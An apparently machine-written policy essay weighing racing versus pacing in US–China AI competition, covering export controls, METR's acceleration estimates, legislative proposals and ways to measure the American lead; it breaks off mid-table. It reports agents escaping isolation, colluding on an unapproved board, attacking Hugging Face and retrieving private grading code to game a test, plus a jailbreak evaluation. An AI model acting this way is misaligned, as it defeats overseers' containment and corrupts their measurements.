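In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, criticizes the idea that a country should win the AI race first and regulate later. Abiri calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a durable lead, regulation slows development enough to matter, and winning adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

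Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index to argue that a lead in AI would not last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri thinks cheaper training, open publication and researchers who change jobs spread knowledge too fast for any country to keep it to itself.

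These figures exaggerate the convergence, because scores on a test bunch together once every good model gets nearly everything right. They are also old. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic forecasts that this gap will matter more as AI takes over AI research, since a company with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms. Yet it puts American models "at least several months" ahead, which is consistent with Sacks's estimate. Abiri was right that a tenfold advantage in compute had not produced a long lead, though it may do so later.

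Advocates of racing can argue that if a lead can vanish within months, a country that pauses for months may lose it. Abiri accepts that sacrificing safety for a short lead could be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, so the disagreement is partly about how much a short lead is worth.

Abiri answers the argument that regulation slows development with cases in which rules did little harm or even helped. A British program that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorization by 40 percent. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that included charging drug companies fees. China also regulates AI and has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023.

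Most of this evidence comes from other industries, and the British companies that completed the program may already have been stronger than the rest. Abiri's drug example offers limited support because a review of 9.9 months, though a great improvement on 26.6, is still longer than the entire lead that Sacks claims for the United States. A Chinese assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, which refutes the claim that Chinese companies work without rules but also shows that rules can cause real delay. Abiri concedes that bad regulation is costly and gives American banking law as an example. The evidence suggests that a well-designed rule need not cause much delay, but nobody knows yet whether American rules for frontier models would be well designed.

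The remaining assumption is that developing advanced AI first makes a country safer. Abiri disputes the argument that democracies must be first in order to build in their values, because others can copy and modify their models, as happened after Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. This is a strong objection to racing with poor security, but it is weaker when a company guards its models well.

Others argue that safety researchers need the newest models to study. Abiri answers that researchers lack understanding, because even with full access they cannot fix the ways today's models already lie and cheat. That may be true of present failures, but more capable models could fail in new ways. Staged development would let researchers study each model before anyone built the next, so their need for new models does not require maximum speed.

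Abiri's model for careful research is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had voluntarily halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on safety rules and then resumed the work. The conference is a good precedent for making civilian research safer, but it did nothing to restrain the secret Soviet germ weapons program.

Abiri also criticizes a narrower view than support for racing as a whole. He defines the Regulation Sacrifice as the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. Many people who want the United States to win would reject that belief, including some who think the country's survival depends on winning.

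### Speed as a way to buy time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the risks of superintelligence are extreme and that a lead would let a country deal with them. He expects AI to start improving itself so quickly that the hardest safety problems arrive within a short period. A country two months ahead would have to rush through that period for fear of its rival, while one two years ahead could stop for six months or devote much of its compute to making its systems trustworthy. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead.

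Aschenbrenner also thinks that the leading country could build defenses and enforce safety rules on everyone else. He dismisses a treaty between equals as "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign would know what it could gain by cheating. Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country might gain everything through a secret crash program. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would get a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

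The strategy requires a large lead, and the American lead may be too small. A six-month delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead. Sacks estimates the lead at six to nine months, and the same delay would use up at least two thirds of that and possibly all of it. If both men's figures are right, the American lead is not yet long enough for the safety work it was supposed to allow.

Going faster might not enlarge the lead either. Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building power plants and data centers faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He noted that in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He expected American algorithms to provide as much advantage as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but thought the companies' security was so weak that China could simply steal them. *America's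 Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier laboratories. If so, faster American research also speeds up Chinese research until the companies improve their security. Aschenbrenner therefore puts securing the laboratories first.

Aschenbrenner's proposed deal has problems too. As he acknowledges, a country about to lose the race has a reason to sabotage the winner first. China would also have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country so strong that nobody could make it keep that promise. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons to argue that leading and then enforcing rules is the only path shown to work. But the Soviet Union agreed to no such deal during the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of its own and helped negotiate the treaty.

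Aschenbrenner's political predictions matter because his plan depends on governments behaving in particular ways. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds those about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. Looser export controls, for example, do not fit the security response he expected. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues, more fundamentally, that presenting AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

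The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted the government to enter the race itself. In November 2024 it called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had cited no evidence that Beijing was seeking AGI for a decisive advantage. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Chinese leadership seemed mostly interested in particular uses of AI and treated it as one priority among many.

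The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from a Washington policy group, took the other view of China. It pointed to two research institutes in Beijing that openly pursue AGI, and to Xi's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. This evidence shows ambition, but an institute's research goals don't amount to a national crash program. The group proposed several Manhattan-style programs in parallel, including a computing cluster on a military base near Washington. It also wanted the president to have options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others turned into weapons against the United States. The memo doesn't provide for slowing down to do safety work. A Chinese official who read it might well conclude that China needed a crash program too.

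### Slowing the rival instead

Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead mainly by restricting what China can get. Its *2028* paper describes two futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. In the other, Washington does not act, and China is only a few months behind, uses AI more widely in its army and economy, and sells cheap systems around the world.

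The gaps are large. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in data centers in Southeast Asia, because American law controls the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill as of May. Chinese laboratories also distill American models by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts and collecting the models' answers.

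Anthropic wants a long lead for a reason similar to Aschenbrenner's. It argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common method of getting around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings support the view that the leading country's standards matter, though a model that refuses malicious requests may still not stay under human control.

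Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so its advice is also good for its business. Its main evidence comes from outside the company, including from Chinese executives who complain of a chip shortage. The forecast of 12 to 24 months is harder to check. When Chinese models come close to American ones, Anthropic attributes this to smuggling and distillation as well as talent. That may be correct, but it makes it hard to say what would count against the theory. Abiri cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which export controls did not reduce innovation. But the study measured research spending and patents, not how much compute Chinese AI developers can use.

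If Anthropic is right about copying, this partly weakens the first premise of the case for racing, which is that very capable AI is coming whoever builds it. A company that keeps up by distilling American models cannot distill one that does not exist, so slower progress in the United States would probably slow China somewhat too. Chinese companies have talented researchers and would not stop, but they might take longer, and nobody has measured how much longer.

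The United States can restrict China without developing AI as fast as it can. It can lengthen its lead by slowing China and use the extra months for safety, which is roughly what Amodei now proposes. Someone can accept that AI is coming, that the first country to have it gains a great deal, and that China would use it worse than the United States would, and still favor pacing its development.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

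Another argument against stopping is that, whatever China intends, a pause could produce the kind of surprise it was meant to prevent. If a government halts the training of more capable models, factories can go on making chips and researchers can go on finding better algorithms. When the halt ends, a developer can use all of these advances in one enormous training run. Suppose the compute available for the largest run triples every year. After a two-year halt, the next run could use nine times as much as the last one, and nobody would have built the models in between, which might have revealed problems while they were still small enough to fix. Whoever broke the pause first would gain the most.

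The risk of a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause is a serious objection to a moratorium that leaves chip production alone. The objection weakens if companies buy fewer chips because they cannot train bigger models, although they would still want chips to run existing ones. A developer could also resume in steps and test each model along the way, unless it feared that a competitor would scale up all at once. Safety research can also advance during a pause, and whether it advances more than computing power does depends on how much researchers can learn from existing models.

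The argument is weaker against pacing than against long halts, since developers would continue to build intermediate models. It also doesn't support racing, because someone who wants AI to improve in small steps has reason to oppose both long halts and training runs that grow as fast as money allows.

### Whether a leader would stop

Aschenbrenner's version of racing is safe only if the country that gets ahead uses its lead for safety. Some evidence suggests that companies will slow themselves briefly. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already has a 14-day "speed limit" on AI building the next AI. OpenAI also paused parts of its development after the Hugging Face attack. But these delays lasted days or weeks, and Aschenbrenner has in mind about six months, at the moment when AI is improving fastest and each month of progress is worth the most.

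The Manhattan Project did not slow down when the threat of a German bomb proved false, and leaders of a successful AI program would probably find reasons to continue too. They would have investors or voters to satisfy, and a system that seemed to work.

The lead that would allow a pause also belongs to the country, but a company would usually decide whether to pause. If the best American company is a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of another American company, it will feel that it can pause for only a month. Getting all the American companies to pause together would require an agreement or a law. Sacks opposes the approval system that could impose such a pause, so the United States could follow his advice, win a long lead and have no way to use it for a pause.

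If the United States cannot see China's progress, as this argument claims, it does not know how large its own lead is. If hidden Chinese progress is a good reason to hurry now, it will still be a good reason after another year of hurrying, because the hidden program might have advanced too. The most a government could do is decide in advance what evidence about China and about its own systems would make it stop, and give someone the authority to act on that evidence. Without such a commitment, a plan to race now and be careful later depends on future leaders being more willing than present ones to slow down while uncertain about China's progress.

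### What the fear of surprise adds

*Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (Pethokoukis, 2026) presents a scenario in which it is late 2022 and a Chinese company has just unveiled the first powerful chatbot, with American efforts a year or two behind. The scenario is an effective way to make Americans feel the fear of surprise. But Chinese companies were in much the same position when ChatGPT appeared, and although the surprise was unpleasant, within a few years they were only months behind. A surprise would be irreversible only if the first country could turn a short lead into permanent superiority, and the fear of surprise is not evidence that it could.

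The main effect of the fear of strategic surprise is to make a lack of evidence count in favor of speed. By this reasoning, the United States must hurry if Chinese laboratories publish impressive models, and must also hurry if they publish nothing, because they may be hiding something. Americans reasoned this way about German physicists and Soviet missiles. Rivals do sometimes hide things, as the Soviets did with their germ weapons, but the reasoning sets no limit on speed. A hidden program could be a month or two years ahead, and no American pace would be fast enough to rule that out.

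The government is also partly responsible for this blindness. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS observed that the United States has no standing ability to compare its emerging technologies with those of its competitors. Intelligence agencies study foreign technology and the Commerce Department studies American technology, but they rarely combine what they know. Building the ability to make these comparisons would cost far less than a crash program.

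If the United States could see Chinese progress clearly, it would still have reasons to stay ahead, guard its models and keep its best chips from China. But it could go only as fast as it needed to keep its lead, and spend the rest of its time on safety. The exception would be AI that improves itself so quickly that a rival could pull far ahead before anyone had time to respond, even if everyone could see it happening. The argument for racing would then depend on how suddenly AI can improve, and China's secrecy would hardly matter.

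## The argument for slowing down

People who want to slow AI down also worry about how suddenly it could improve. They agree with advocates of racing that very capable AI is coming and that it matters who builds it. But they doubt that whoever builds it will be able to control it, and a country would gain nothing by being first to build a system that nobody can stop. Their argument has five premises:

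1. AI's capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to control them.
2. A race leaves developers less time for safety work.
3. If a developer loses control of a very capable system, every country suffers, including the developer's own.
4. Researchers can now put extra time to good use.
5. The United States can slow down somewhat and still stay ahead of China.

Someone who doubts only that the United States can stay ahead may still want a slowdown, but would have to persuade China to join or accept losing the lead. The argument also includes a judgment that slowing AI is worth slower progress in medicine and much else. Amodei, the argument's best-known advocate, wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

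### How fast AI is improving

The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined unpublished data on models, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

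METR's estimate comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

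*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. They are confident that faster growth in compute does not explain it, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of their evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

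One doubling of the rate does not yet prove recursive self-improvement, in which each round of progress speeds up the next. Good coding tools could have given Anthropic a single large boost that now levels off. METR would need to see whether the rate keeps rising to tell the two apart. Still, the estimate suggests that pacing would be less drastic than it may sound. If Anthropic halved its present speed, it would return to its pace of 2024 and early 2025, which few people considered slow at the time.

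Speed is a problem only if control doesn't keep up, and AI can help with safety research too. METR's other report of the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is better evidence on whether control is keeping up. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it cited what it expected of future models, not what it had observed. METR published its doubts nearly four months after 15 July. At the doubled rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven months.

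### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents worked together to pursue goals that none of them could have achieved alone.

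The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test. OpenAI says five agents also ran commands on its research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. Amodei describes the group as a "fanatically devoted collective" in which agents sacrificed themselves for the others' success.

Although the attack did little harm, Amodei is worried about what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also argues that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, since other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

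The attack is strong evidence that a leading company could not contain its own agents. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's attempt to isolate them failed for hundreds of agents at once. The attack is weaker evidence about what a more capable swarm would do. The investigators had only six days on site, so their account of the agents' motives is tentative. An agent pursuing a better score also has no obvious reason to take over the internet, unless that would improve the score or its aims change as it becomes more capable. Amodei forecasts that such a swarm will become possible between March and September 2027.

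### Why a race makes loss of control more likely

A company that tests its model for another month bears the whole loss from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer model. In a close race, that month might put the company behind its rivals, so each company has a reason to test less than all of them would prefer. Some employees think this is already happening. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, or making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Such figures are personal judgments,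 and nobody has a reliable method for producing them. But both men know the work from the inside and had little to gain by speaking out.

Governments might seem less exposed to this pressure, because a government that loses control of an AI system harms its own citizens too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, centers on this point. It argues that trying to build AGI before its competitors is not in a powerful country's self-interest.

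Advocates of slowing down argue that supporters of racing understate its harms. They think racing would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, including the risk that nuclear deterrence becomes unstable, and would make technical safety research less likely to succeed. They also think the prize may be smaller than it looks, because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers completely. International cooperation, they argue, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of what racing is meant to achieve at much less risk.

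The argument about costs is the most convincing of these, because it holds even for a government that cares only about its own country. But the case for slowing down also depends, more than it first appears, on the argument about alternatives. If China refuses to cooperate, the United States has to choose between racing and letting China go ahead alone, and racing could still be the better choice even if it is very dangerous and the prize is modest. If loss of control is the main danger, a Chinese project that runs the same risks could harm Americans just as badly. American restraint would not make the country safe, but it would still help, because one reckless project is less dangerous than two and China would have less reason to hurry.

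### What researchers could do with more time

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause then would have made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about the risks of later systems was, he says, like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", because they do deceive and cheat, and researchers can now observe the problem they are trying to solve.

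The same reasoning could count against slowing down now. If superintelligence differs from today's models as much as they differ from those of 2023, researchers in 2029 may think that their colleagues of 2026 were also studying bacteria. Amodei's case depends on today's failures resembling those of much more capable systems. The Hugging Face attack gives this some support, because the agents coordinated in secret and interfered with their own grading, as researchers have long feared stronger AI would. No one knows whether a remedy that works on these agents would also work on a superintelligence.

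Slowing down would give legislators, not just safety researchers, more time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In the four years it took AI to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major companies, Congress could hardly begin to act. If legislators are that slow, a pause in 2023 would have been useful after all, even if alignment researchers had learned nothing from it.

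Anthropic has tried using a delay of its own. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the move. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to Parekh, more than 100 technical employees are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who had already moved. A company can clearly find useful work to do in six weeks, but most of what Anthropic can count is ordinary computer security. That work protects a model from thieves but does little to make it trustworthy, and nobody has a comparable count for alignment.

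### From an open letter to a legal speed limit

The proposals for slowing down became more specific over the second half of 2026. The employees' July letter left open how fast AI should be developed. When akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on 28 July, it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The number of signatures suggests that worry about speed was common inside the companies, though it does not show what the signatories would give up for a slower pace.

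Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps: outside evaluators, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would check that each company kept its safety promises and report incidents. They would examine how models are trained as well as the finished products, because a promise to go slowly means little if nobody can verify it. Companies in democratic countries would need government help to agree on limits, partly because competitors who jointly hold back products may violate antitrust law. The steps could happen in any order, and Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

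The November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It has five principles, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.
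- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build future ones.
- An agency could stop the training or use of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh observes that the powers to block training together come close to requiring a license to train. By contrast, the essay that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published the same day called for shared limits on AI's capabilities but did not say who would enforce them.

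The waiting period is the most novel part. Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model on 1 March. With a 60-day wait, it could use the model for safety work immediately. Until the end of April, its researchers could still develop the next model, but only with help from older ones. The wait would slow research only a little while people do most of the work, and more as AI takes over, because researchers would always be working with assistants two or three months out of date.

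Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone AI that can fully automate AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians with wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. If the rule covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could try to advance in steps too small to count, and the delay would shrink.

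Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment, and Amodei may lengthen it. Lifland estimates that it would postpone the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considered the six-week postponement of the training run "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, however, that postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he suspects this is a slight underestimate.

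Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what the law should limit. In September Amodei suggested either capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that become too capable for their safeguards. He now prefers blocking models, because this rewards companies for making them safer, while a cap would slow down even a company whose safety work was excellent. Lifland prefers a cap. To block models, regulators have to judge whether each one is safe enough, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for them to avoid contested decisions. A cap requires them only to measure computing power and check what companies use it for.

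### A few months or many years

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI's course and proposes policies for it. The group supports much of Amodei's plan but doesn't think it would achieve its purpose. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that an extra year or two would help greatly. The AI Futures Project thinks researchers need many years to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. The group concludes that the United States cannot gain enough time alone and must seek an agreement with China.

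It therefore recommends that the United States temporarily pause its own AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that Washington is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach a deal to slow down together. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing, while trying to slow China by other means.

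Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks a pause would be a blunder, because a country might have to resume later from a worse position. He prefers pacing, in which a government adjusts the speed of AI development to what institutions can handle. But twelve days before Amodei's second essay, he complained that no one knew what pacing meant in practice.

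The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a useful precedent for a pause during negotiations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they discussed a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests it had prepared in secret, and the three countries signed a partial ban in 1963. So a pause can lead to an agreement even if it breaks down first. But the talks took almost five years, and an American lead in AI of several months would give negotiators much less time.

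The main dispute is over how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, Amodei's program might be enough, and a pause would risk the lead for little benefit. If it takes ten years, his program would mostly postpone the disaster by a few months. Neither side can prove its estimate, because no one has yet aligned a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's plan handles this uncertainty better in one respect, because it calls for waiting until researchers know how to proceed safely, however long that takes. But it depends far more on China, and its fallback is a slower version of the race it is meant to prevent.

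### Who would set the pace

Many critics doubt Anthropic's motives. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Trent sees slowing the "frontier" as a way for the leading companies to protect their position from competitors. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, grants that the call for pacing may be sincere but notes that the extra time would also help the frontier companies strategically. Mowshowitz (2026), who wants more caution than Amodei does, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to Anthropic's claim that it leads the industry toward better safety practices by example. To set that example from the front, he argues, the company must also race to superintelligence, which encourages its competitors to race.

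Karpf (2026) gives the fullest criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believes that Amodei means what he writes but thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf objects most to the embedded evaluators. Banks admit supervisors because the government forces them to and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators earn much less, they will eventually apply for those jobs, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic.

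METR's work at Anthropic provides evidence on some of this. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It reported that the models may have crossed a warning threshold, a finding that an evaluator beholden to the company would have been tempted to leave out. But Anthropic could redact whatever it wanted, and METR could only disclose that there had been redactions. Evaluators in this position have no power to stop a company, though they can embarrass it.

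Amodei's November proposals answer part of the criticism Karpf made in September. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators and the government to have the power to block training. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, and states to be free to pass stricter laws. Rules that cover only companies near the frontier would not burden small competitors, though they could hold back a company that was about to catch up. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore weaker against the November plan than against voluntary promises. It would become stronger again if Congress passed only the parts that Anthropic already follows.

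A company's interests also don't show whether its warnings are true. Anthropic would benefit from some forms of regulation whether or not AI is dangerous, and its interests don't make METR's figures any more or less reliable. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence of how much it can be trusted to act alone. It recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has imposed 14 days on itself, a difference that The Straits Times attributes to pressure to keep up in the race. Anthropic had earlier argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. That is a reason to doubt companies that police themselves and the best argument for a law that binds all of them.

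### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. But he hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, which is more than the whole lead.

To close this gap, Amodei relies on holding China back. He wrote that export controls and related measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a claim that Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes with disapproval. But Amodei fears a destructive swarm of agents by 2027, and on his schedule the lead would still be widening in 2029 or later. Slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to copy, and an agreement with China would make the size of the lead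 less important, but neither effect is certain. The United States can plausibly slow down by a few months without falling behind, but Amodei is more confident than the evidence allows that export controls can gain it a year or two.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about education and AI, thinks that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A country might have the best model while its rival has more AI at work in factories and vehicles, and drones require minerals and factories as well as software. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This criticism is unfair, because Amodei considers both the possibility that Chinese projects lose control of their systems and the possibility that they keep control and use them to dominate democracies.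 But Bauschard is right that "the lead" could mean many different things, and that a few months' advantage on tests of frontier models may matter less in a war than either side of the debate assumes.

### Secrecy and alarm

Advocates of pacing treat ignorance about their own systems as a reason to slow down, which is open to an objection similar to the one against racing out of ignorance about China. Nobody can prove that a new model holds no unpleasant surprises, so fear of them would justify any delay. Amodei's proposal to stop models at set levels of capability is partly an attempt to avoid this problem by setting out in advance what companies must show before they can continue. No one has yet agreed on the levels or on what would count as safe enough.

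A better argument about rivals is that a race makes surprises more likely, because it gives everyone reasons to hide what they know. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This may well have been prudent, since a less careful company could have used the details. But it means that neither Congress nor Beijing can judge for itself how quickly Anthropic is advancing. Chinese leaders know that an American company has roughly doubled its speed with AI's help, and that it is hiding how it did so.

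They could respond by hurrying or by taking hostile action. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research division of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is a scenario, not a prediction, but it follows from the same reasoning that leads Americans to fear a Chinese breakthrough.

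Pacing would reduce this danger only if China believed that the United States was holding back. A Chinese commentator in Global Times called Amodei's remarks "hostile" and "groundless". The AI Futures Project's pause would be a clearer signal of restraint, but it would also leave Americans more exposed to a secret Chinese program. A lasting agreement would therefore need inspectors who could see at least as much as METR saw at Anthropic. Each government would have to let a rival's inspectors examine details that Anthropic would not let METR publish.

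## How to judge the American lead and what a rival could hide

The size of the American lead limits how far the United States can slow down, but nobody can measure it directly. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, count chips and compare sales. In 2026 such methods put Chinese models between a couple of weeks and nine months behind American ones, and China's AI compute at about a seventh of America's. A government worried about surprise most needs to know about models that a company has finished and kept to itself, and none of these methods covers them.

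### Months behind

The usual way to measure the lead is to find the American model that performed about as well as a new Chinese one and count the months between their release dates. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. It found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

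In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap roughly updates the earlier figure, though it leaves out the models that Chinese companies keep closed.

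The federal government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. To evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated AI models like students who take the same exams. It assumed that each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

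p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and measured how many months apart the lines were. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

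CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives no figure in months, but one can work it out from the release dates of the American models that did about as well. The answer depends heavily on who chooses the tests and what they cover:

| Chinese model | Tests | American models at the same level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
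| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
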